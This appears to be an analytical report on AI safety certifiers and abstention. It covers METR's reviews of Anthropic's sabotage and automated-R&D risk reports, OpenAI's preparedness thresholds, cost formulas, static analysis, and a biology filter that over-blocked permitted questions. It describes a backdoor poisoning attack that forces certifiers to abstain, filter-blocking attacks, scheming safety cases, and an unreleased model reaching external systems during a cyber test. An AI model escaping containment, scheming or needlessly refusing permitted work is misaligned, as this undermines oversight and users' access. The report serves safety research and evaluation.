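METR has reviewed Anthropic's assessments since 2025, usually with access to non-public material. Its first review, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), covered Opus 4 and 4.1 and agreed that the risk of sabotage was very low. *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found the evidence on Opus 4.6 generally clear but in need of more analysis in places.

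METR was more critical of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. It put more than two dozen questions to the company and, in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion about automated research. METR (2026) expected Anthropic to change the public version in response.

In the autumn METR measured the acceleration itself (summarised in Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). Over 11 weeks a small team studied internal performance data, computing power, staffing and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice the earlier pace, and tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. The estimated speedup ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell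 to 1.4 times when the comparison included other companies' models.

The threshold is 2, which lies inside METR's range, so the estimate neither establishes a doubling nor rules one out. The range comes from different methods of analysis and is not a confidence bound, but a proper bound is unlikely to be narrower. On this evidence the right verdict is to abstain, and the policy no longer specifies what should happen after an abstention.

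METR published a similar conclusion. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it "plausible that they had crossed their early warning threshold at the time". Anthropic had reported in August that Claude wrote a large majority of the code the company merged and that research was significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast. An early warning threshold is meant to be crossed while the risk is still low, so the disagreement is more about whether the threshold had been crossed than about the level of risk.

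Readers cannot settle the question themselves. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR adds that much of this evidence could be interpreted in several ways and that Anthropic's researchers were very uncertain about it too. Anthropic did not have to give METR this access, because it had judged that the threshold had not been crossed. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that elects part of the board, can also request a review, but Mowshowitz pointed out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the trust had not requested one of the August report.

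Days after METR published, Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and again judged that the threshold had not been crossed. Mowshowitz accepts Anthropic's conclusions on biology and, tentatively, on misalignment, but rejects its conclusion on this threshold.

### OpenAI's precautionary classifications

OpenAI encountered the same difficulty with a slightly different policy, its *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, which has two capability levels, High and Critical. The company does not deploy a model at the High level until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk, and it requires safeguards for a model at the Critical level even during development. A group of senior staff recommends what counts as sufficient, and leadership decides.

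In July 2025 OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, a system that browses the web and runs code for its user, as High in biology and chemistry. It had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but acted as a precaution, as Anthropic had two months earlier. It took the same precaution with GPT-5's reasoning model that August. Coulton (2025) reported for Bloomberg, in *OpenAI*, that by December the company was planning as though new models could pose a High risk, with cybersecurity as the main concern.

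If a developer assumes in advance that a model has a dangerous capability, nobody has to run a saturated test. Safety then depends entirely on the safeguards and on the next threshold up, where making the same assumption is much more burdensome. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026) describes what happened at that higher threshold in August 2026. An unreleased model got into external systems during an internal cyber test, and OpenAI paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), tightened its containment and began rewriting the framework.

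In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* introduced safety cases and a review before a model moves from research to staff use, and again before release. This returns to the default Anthropic had in 2025, under which a model stays at its current stage until someone makes a convincing argument for moving it. The new process also covers use inside the company, which OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a document about its legal duties in California and the European Union, covers only in some circumstances. How much protection the safety cases offer will depend on how often reviewers reject them.

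### Did precaution work, or did the test dissolve?

In Kaplan's account of 2025, the certifier worked as designed. The tests became inconclusive, the company said so, and it applied the safeguards before anyone had proof that they were needed. Later evidence supports him. Anthropic came to believe that its models do have CB-1 capabilities, and by then the protections had been in place for almost a year. If the policy had required proof of danger first, Opus 4 would have been released under ASL-2. METR's agreement that the overall risk remained low also supports his account, although it concerns sabotage and automated research, not weapons.

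Chris Painter, METR's policy director, was more pessimistic after reading a draft of the third version. gu-log's *Anthropic Tears Up Its Own Safety Promise* (2026) quotes him as seeing a company in "triage mode", because methods for assessing and reducing risk were not keeping up with capabilities. He worried about "frog-boiling", in which danger could grow a little with each report without triggering an alarm because there were no binary thresholds. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that people had made important decisions based on the promises that Anthropic withdrew, and that the new policy's basic principle is flexibility.

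Anthropic can fairly answer part of this criticism. A yes-or-no threshold that no test can resolve gives a false sense of precision, and the public may learn more from a frank 186-page report than from a bare "not crossed". Mowshowitz himself was sceptical of the risk reports but changed his mind because Anthropic disclosed alarming things it could have kept quiet.

The two accounts fit different thresholds. For known weapons, Anthropic decided beforehand what would follow if it abstained, then abstained and accepted the consequence. For automated research, the ability that it found hard to rule out in February 2026 is no longer a threshold. The replacement is much harder to reach, and doubt no longer triggers anything. This could happen without bad faith, and METR's finding of low risk suggests that it has done little harm so far, but it is what Painter's worry would look like in practice.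 CB-2 falls between the two. Crossing it would extend the ASL-3 protections to more kinds of request, so a fallback exists. But the wording changed in the same year that the evidence became ambiguous, and no published result would force Anthropic to conclude that the threshold had been crossed.

Anthropic concedes in the policy that it cannot yet specify in advance which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold. As a partial remedy, it suggests adding thresholds that come earlier or are easier to measure, with milder consequences. METR's estimate of the pace of progress would be a natural basis for one. For example, an outside review could become compulsory when the pace reached 1.5 times the old one, without anyone first having to agree on whether it had doubled.

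## How the certifiers compare, and when abstention makes one useless

Certifiers range from programs that prove bounds on a few hundred neurons to a company that judges its own most capable model. They differ in what they certify and in what happens when they abstain.

| Certifier | What a certificate claims | Grade of soundness | Assumption most likely to fail | Form of abstention | Coverage found | Fallback |
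|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network verification | Outputs stay within bounds for every input in a region | Proved | The tool has no bugs and the deployed arithmetic matches the proof | "Unknown" or a timeout | α,β-CROWN solved 94% of competition instances in 2026 | A longer run or ordinary testing |
| Randomized smoothing | Small changes to an input do not alter the smoothed classifier's label | Statistical | The deployed system is the smoothed classifier | No clear majority, or too small a radius | 74% of ImageNet images correct and certified at radius 0.5, 29% at radius 3 | Another classifier or a person |
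| Selective classification | The error rate among answered cases is below a target | Statistical | New cases resemble the calibration set | No answer | 85% of CIFAR-10 images at a 5% target | Human review |
| Conformal abstention | Wrong answers are rare on average | Statistical | New questions resemble the calibration questions | "I don't know", or deleted claims | 35% of TriviaQA questions with a 10% limit on overall risk | A search, a better model or a person |
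| Cyber inability template | The model cannot give an attacker the help they need | Argued | Evaluators brought out the model's full ability | Reviewers reject the case | None measured; the strongest models of 2026 would fail the apprentice threshold | Safeguards and a control argument |
| Google DeepMind's scheming case | The model cannot cause severe harm by scheming | Argued | A model that fails the tests lacks the ability | Neither ability can be ruled out | Every model with published results | Monitoring and other safeguards |
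| Capability thresholds at Anthropic and OpenAI | The model is below a dangerous level of ability | Argued | The tests can still tell safe models from dangerous ones | "Cannot rule out" | For known weapons, Claude Sonnet 3.7 but not Claude Opus 4 | Stronger safeguards |

The coverage figures should not be used to rank the certifiers. The 94% that Ladner and colleagues report includes counterexamples as well as proofs, and the proposers of several benchmarks had removed the easy instances. The scheming case has perfect coverage so far, but that is useful only if its certificates are true.

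Nor is 35% obviously bad or 94% obviously good. That depends on the cost of an abstention and of a false certificate.

### Break-even coverage

Suppose a user has a stream of cases and a fallback, such as human review, that could handle all of them for F each. Running the certifier costs c per case. It certifies a share κ of the cases (its coverage) and sends the rest to the fallback. A share ε of its certificates is false, and each false one causes a loss L. Assume for now that the fallback never makes mistakes.

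Using the fallback on everything costs F per case. With the certifier, the average cost is

c + (1 − κ)F + κεL.

This is below F when c is less than κ(F − εL), so the certifier pays when

κ > c/(F − εL).

The right-hand side is the break-even coverage, which exists only if F is greater than εL. Otherwise each certificate loses, on average, at least as much as it saves, and raising coverage does not help.

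With c = 1, F = 20, L = 10,000 and ε = 0.001, each certificate saves 20 in review and loses 10 to errors on average, so the certifier is worth using only if it certifies more than one case in ten. At ε = 0.0019, the net saving per certificate is only 1, and the break-even coverage rises to 100%. At ε = 0.002, the expected losses cancel the saving in review, so the certifier isn't worth using at any coverage. Nearly doubling ε can therefore make a useful certifier useless, even if it abstains no more often. It also takes a lot of evidence to establish that ε is low enough. Showing with 95% confidence that it is below 0.001 requires checking about 3,000 certificates and finding none false.

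A high abstention rate can be tolerable by this standard. *SIFT* (2026) presents a method for checking whether a model's written reasoning faithfully reflects how it reached its answer. The method's certified setting abstains on 51% of cases, which *SIFT* calls unacceptable for most deployments. At the costs in the example and with ε = 0.001, a checker with that abstention rate would lower the average cost from 20 to 16.1. *SIFT* also finds that the best coverage varies widely with the costs of errors and review, which seems a better conclusion than rejecting a 51% abstention rate in general.

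Real reviewers do make mistakes. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026), which is about software that reads financial documents, allows for this. If review leaves an error with probability r, it is worth its cost only when the probability that the software is right is below

1 − r − F/L.

With the costs above and r = 0.001, a person should check anything that is less than 99.7% likely to be right. A fallible reviewer adds rL to the cost of the fallback, so the break-even coverage becomes c/(F + rL − εL). At ε = 0.0019, this is 9%, compared with 100% for a perfect reviewer. Assuming a perfect reviewer can therefore make a useful certifier look useless.

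Reviewers can also be too unreliable to be worth using. In the simulations in *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026), sending doubtful cases to human reviewers saved money only when the reviewers erred on fewer than 18% of those cases. The highest review cost worth paying rose from 0.82 to 4.35 as the penalty for a missed case rose from 5 to 50.

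Finally, the user could accept every case without any check, at an average cost of μL, where μ is the share of cases that are unsafe. If μ is 0.15%, this costs 15, compared with 20 for reviewing everything. A certifier with ε = 0.001 would now need coverage above 60% to cost less than 15. When unsafe cases are rare enough, a certifier can cost less than reviewing every case but more than accepting every case unchecked.

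### One decision about a frontier model

The formula works best for many small decisions, such as reading invoices or sorting X-rays, because the user can estimate ε by checking a sample, and the savings from true certificates cover the loss from an occasional false one. Over 1,000 certificates, the user in the example saves 20,000 in review and expects to lose 10,000 to one false certificate.

A developer deciding about its best model has only one case, so coverage is either 0 or 100%. Suppose, using invented numbers, that stronger safeguards would cost $100 million and fully prevent a $1 trillion catastrophe. Certifying the model as safe without those safeguards makes sense only if the certificate has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of being false. Showing this from a track record would take about 30,000 certificates without a false one. A developer issues only a handful a year, so the value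 of ε would have to come from somebody's confidence in an argument.

The losses don't average out either. A company can't make up for a catastrophe with savings on its next thousand models, and many people would refuse to put a price on one at all. The developer pays for the safeguards, but most of the loss would fall on other people. If the developer counts only its own share of L, a certificate will look worthwhile at a much higher ε than the public should accept.

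The inequality is still a useful check on an argument, because anyone who certifies a model instead of applying the fallback is committed to believing that ε is below F/L. If they can't defend that belief, they should abstain. A single abstention is not a sign of a bad certifier, as Anthropic's decision on Claude Opus 4 showed.

People can also learn enough from an abstention to make it worth the effort. The review in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* did not find the case complete, but it gave the developer a list of gaps to close. For decisions of this kind, a certifier is useless if its abstentions have no consequences or if it would have certified the model whatever the tests showed.

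### What the average abstention rate hides

Across many cases, a certifier can have high coverage and save hardly any effort. Suppose that 80% of cases take a reviewer 5 units of effort and the other 20% take 80, so the average is still 20. A certifier with ε = 0.001 certifies exactly the quick ones. The average total per case is now 1 for the certifier, 16 for reviewing the hard cases and 8 for false certificates, or 25, which is worse than the 20 for reviewing everything. The formula put the break-even coverage at 10%, yet the certifier is a net loss at 80%. F in the formula has to be the fallback's average effort on the cases that get certificates, which here is only 5.

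Certifiers tend to certify easy cases first, as Kotte's did when nearly all of its certificates went to JSON extraction. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) proves that when the review budget is limited, the best policy sends reviewers the cases where they are expected to save the most, so each increase in the budget achieves less than the one before. The first cases that a certifier removes from review may be those where review was doing little good.

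Abstentions and errors can also fall unevenly on groups of people. Jones and colleagues measured this by comparing each selective classifier with a hypothetical one that gave the same numbers of right and wrong answers but distributed them at random, regardless of group. The real classifiers did substantially worse than the hypothetical ones on the worst group. Conformal prediction sets have a similar problem. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* reports that, on loan-default data, sets calibrated on all cases together contained the correct class for only 57.7% of cases in the rarer class. Calibrating each class separately raised this to 90.3%.

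### Forced abstention

An average measured before deployment may not hold if someone later tries to make the certifier abstain. Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz (2021), in *Availability Attacks Against Neural Network Certifiers Based on Backdoors*, showed how an attacker can do this. They added 1% more images to the training data of a network that recognises handwritten digits, each with a small white square in the corner and a random label. The network learned that a digit with a white square could have any label, so its scores for the different labels were too close together for the certifier to prove much about such images.

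In one test, which allowed each pixel to change by up to 2% of the brightness range, the certifier proved robustness for 91.5% of ordinary images but 15.7% of those with the square. The attack did not reduce the network's accuracy on ordinary images, so a developer who tested the network on them would have noticed nothing. The largest drop in any experiment was 95 percentage points. The existing defences that Lorenz and colleagues tried had little or no effect.

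The attack sometimes failed, with arguably worse results. On networks trained to be easy to certify, the certifier still proved robustness to changes of up to 5% for 93.6% of the marked images. But networks trained this way averaged only 8.8% accuracy on marked images, so most of those robust answers must have been wrong, even though the certificates were true.

For a self-driving car, the equivalent of the white square could be a sticker on a road sign that forces the driver to take over. For an app store that scans for malware, it could be a few lines of code in a popular library, which would send thousands of harmless apps to human reviewers. Lorenz and colleagues point out that a person takes roughly a thousand times as long as a network to classify an input, so a modest rise in abstentions can overwhelm the people who have to handle them.

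Suppose a certifier normally abstains on 5% of cases, and its operator has enough reviewers to handle 10%. If the certifier abstains on 85% of an attacker's inputs, the attacker can exceed the reviewers' capacity by supplying just over 6% of the traffic. The operator then has to let cases through unchecked or make everyone wait. Language model filters have the same weakness. *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword* (2024) describes attacks that make a filter block a legitimate user's requests.

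### Several certificates at once

Many tasks need more than one certificate. An AI agent that takes ten steps may need a certificate for each. If each certifier has 90% coverage and the abstentions are independent, all ten certificates are issued in 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, of cases. For 90% joint coverage, each certifier would need almost 99%. Without independence, joint coverage can range from zero, when no two certifiers abstain on the same case, to 90%, when they all abstain on the same cases.

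The break-even coverage rises at the same time. Suppose each certifier has c = 1 and ε = 0.0001, with F and L as before. A single certifier is worth using if its coverage is above about 5%. With ten, the chance that at least one certificate is false is about 0.001. Even if we stop at the first abstention, we run 6.5 certifiers per case on average. The break-even coverage is then 65% but the actual coverage is 35%, so the ten are useless together even though each is well worth using alone.

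### What programmers put up with

Software developers have decades of experience with this problem. A static analyser examines a program without running it. A sound one, such as Astrée, raises an alarm at every operation it can't prove free of run-time errors like division by zero. A false alarm is therefore an abstention on a safe operation.

École Normale Supérieure's *The Astrée Static Analyzer* puts the typical false alarm rate of general-purpose analysers at 10% to 20% of a program's basic operations. Even at 1%, an analyser would raise 1,000 false alarms on a program with 100,000 operations. Its coverage would be 99% of operations, but it could not certify the program, because a program is free of run-time errors only if every operation is.

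Astrée did far better on the software it was built for. In November 2003 it proved, with no false alarms, that the Airbus A340's 132,000-line primary flight control software had no run-time errors. The analysis took 80 minutes on an ordinary computer.

Getting to zero alarms can take work. In *Astrée*, Delmas and Souyris describe analysing a program of about 200,000 lines at Airbus. The first run produced 467 alarms. Many came from one routine, for which Astrée computed a range of outputs about 200 times as wide as the range of inputs. The outputs of one use of the routine fed into another, where the computed range grew to the largest the number format allows. Airbus could not fix this itself, so Astrée's developers added an option that made the analyser widen its ranges less often, and 327 alarms remained.

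Many of the remaining alarms came from a table-lookup routine. Astrée had mixed entries from different rows, which made a division by zero seem possible. The engineers set it to analyse each row separately, much as a neural network verifier splits a region, and the number of alarms fell to 11. At least one of these identified a real possibility of dividing by zero. The engineers eventually eliminated all the alarms.

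Airbus insists on zero alarms for practical reasons. Souyris and Delmas explain in *Experimental Assessment of Astrée on Safety-Critical Avionics Software* that an engineer has to trace each alarm backwards through the program to find out whether it is false, which is slow and error-prone. One alarm can also hide another, so an engineer can't safely skip one that looks unimportant. For example, if a program computes 1/X twice in a row and X might be zero, Astrée warns only about the first division, because it assumes that the program stops there if X is zero.

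Most developers are less patient. Coverity sells a deliberately unsound analyser, which looks for as many errors as it can without promising to find them all. In *A Few Billion Lines of Code Later*, its developers (Bessey, Block and colleagues, 2010) report that a false alarm rate above 30% easily causes trouble: "People ignore the tool." They aim for less than 20%. The first few reports matter most, and users dismiss even true alarms if they don't understand them. The company dropped some checks because their results were too hard to explain. It also avoids time limits in the analysis where it can, because users want the same result on every run.

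*Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* describes stricter limits. Google counts an alarm as effectively false if the developer does nothing about it, even if it was correct. It allows up to 10% of these among the comments that developers see when colleagues review their code, and its tools team disables an analyser that exceeds this until somebody improves it. An earlier tool, FindBugs, lost developers' confidence. In one company-wide effort in 2009, engineers reviewed 3,954 of its warnings and fixed 640. (The article admits that its first author chose the 10% somewhat arbitrarily, though it seems to suit developers.)

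These percentages are shares of the *alarms*, and a certifier for rare dangers will score badly on that measure. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 cases are unsafe, and a sound certifier certifies 90% of the safe ones. It abstains on the 10 unsafe cases and on 99 safe ones, so 91% of its abstentions are false alarms. To get below Coverity's 30%, it would have to certify 99.6% of the safe cases. A reviewer who finds nothing wrong in nine cases out of ten may well start to approve them without looking, and then the fallback no longer catches the errors we assumed it would in the calculation.

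The problem also gets worse with time. Chou (2005), in *False positives over time*, observes that developers fix real defects and leave the false alarms. If 30 of 100 alarms are false and developers fix 60 of the 70 real defects, three quarters of the 40 remaining alarms are false.

Designers can make alarms impossible to ignore. Google's developers ignored compiler warnings, so the company turned selected checks into errors that stop the program from being built. It tolerates no false alarms from these checks, and it fixes every existing case in its code before turning a check into an error. Safeguards that switch on automatically after an abstention can't be ignored either, but everyone notices when they are wrong.

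### Claude Fable 5's biology filter

Claude Fable 5 has classifiers that look for dangerous biology, and when one fires, the system hands the request to the less capable Opus 5. Anthropic deliberately launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked this way, according to its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). Users noticed in the summer of 2026. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘Access versus catastrophe’: Anthropic reopens biology on its top model* that the over-blocking became a running joke, and some users had sessions stop in the middle of a task.

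In August, Anthropic rewrote the rules for what the classifier should block, consulted experts and retrained it. In the company's tests, this cut biology-related handovers by about 85%. Questions about symptoms, lab results and schoolwork now mostly get through. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to Opus 5, so professional researchers can't yet use Fable 5 for much of their work.

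The filter resembles a certifier that abstains too often, but it is not sound, because no theorem or confidence bound limits the chance that a request it lets through is dangerous. Anthropic checked that the new version would still "generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research, but did not publish how often either version misses such a request. Without those two miss rates, nobody outside Anthropic can tell how much of the 85% came from each of the two changes it describes, a classifier that distinguishes better and a smaller safety margin.

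The launch decision is still easy to defend. Waiting for a better filter would have delayed the model by weeks or months for everyone, including the many users who never ask about biology. Most people also lost fairly little from the fallback, because Opus 5 can explain a blood test. A virologist who needed the stronger model lost a lot, which an average over all users would not show.

### Ways to reduce the damage

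A developer whose certifier abstains too often can narrow the claim, redesign the system, improve the score, accept more risk or make the fallback less burdensome.

Narrowing the claim is often the quickest way to raise coverage. Astrée proves that a flight control program has no run-time errors, a much weaker claim than that it flies the aircraft correctly. Smoothing certifies far more images at radius 0.5 than at radius 3. The coverage is real, but whatever the narrower claim leaves out must be checked another way. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, the maintainer of a widely used software testing library makes a similar complaint about proposals to prove AI systems safe relative to a formal model of the world. Someone must then show that the model matches the world, so the problem remains and "you've just moved it around a bit". Narrowing a claim just as the evidence becomes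 ambiguous, as with Anthropic's thresholds, is also hard to distinguish from lowering the standard.

Redesigning the system has the best record. The Airbus programs are easy to analyse because engineers generate them from diagrams, using a small library of components. Their loops are short, and the user can tell Astrée the maximum number of clock ticks in a flight. But Delmas and Souyris warn that any change to a program may make the analysis too imprecise again, and the customer then needs help from the tool's developers. Neural networks can be redesigned too, but certified training greatly reduces their accuracy. It may be more promising to certify a small conventional program around a large model, such as one that checks every payment an agent makes against a limit. The proof would then cover the limit but not the model's judgement.

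A better confidence score lets the certifier answer more cases under the same guarantee, so it is the obvious thing to try first. But it can't reduce abstention below the minimum set by the base risk, and a developer who changes the score has to recalibrate it.

Accepting more risk is easier than any of these, but it helps only if coverage rises a lot. In the running example, a certifier with ε = 0.001 and 30% coverage saves 2 per case. If the user lets ε rise to 0.0015, each certificate saves half as much, so coverage has to reach 60% to save the same amount. If coverage rises only to 45%, the user is worse off than before.

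If the fallback's cost F drops from 20 to 12, the break-even coverage rises from 10% to 50%, so the certifier with 30% coverage is no longer worth using. It is better to drop it and send every case to the fallback. The user is still much better off than before, because this costs 12, whereas the old combination cost 18. Similarly, if safeguards against dangerous capabilities became cheap and reliable enough to put on every model, developers would have little reason to argue about which models could do without them.
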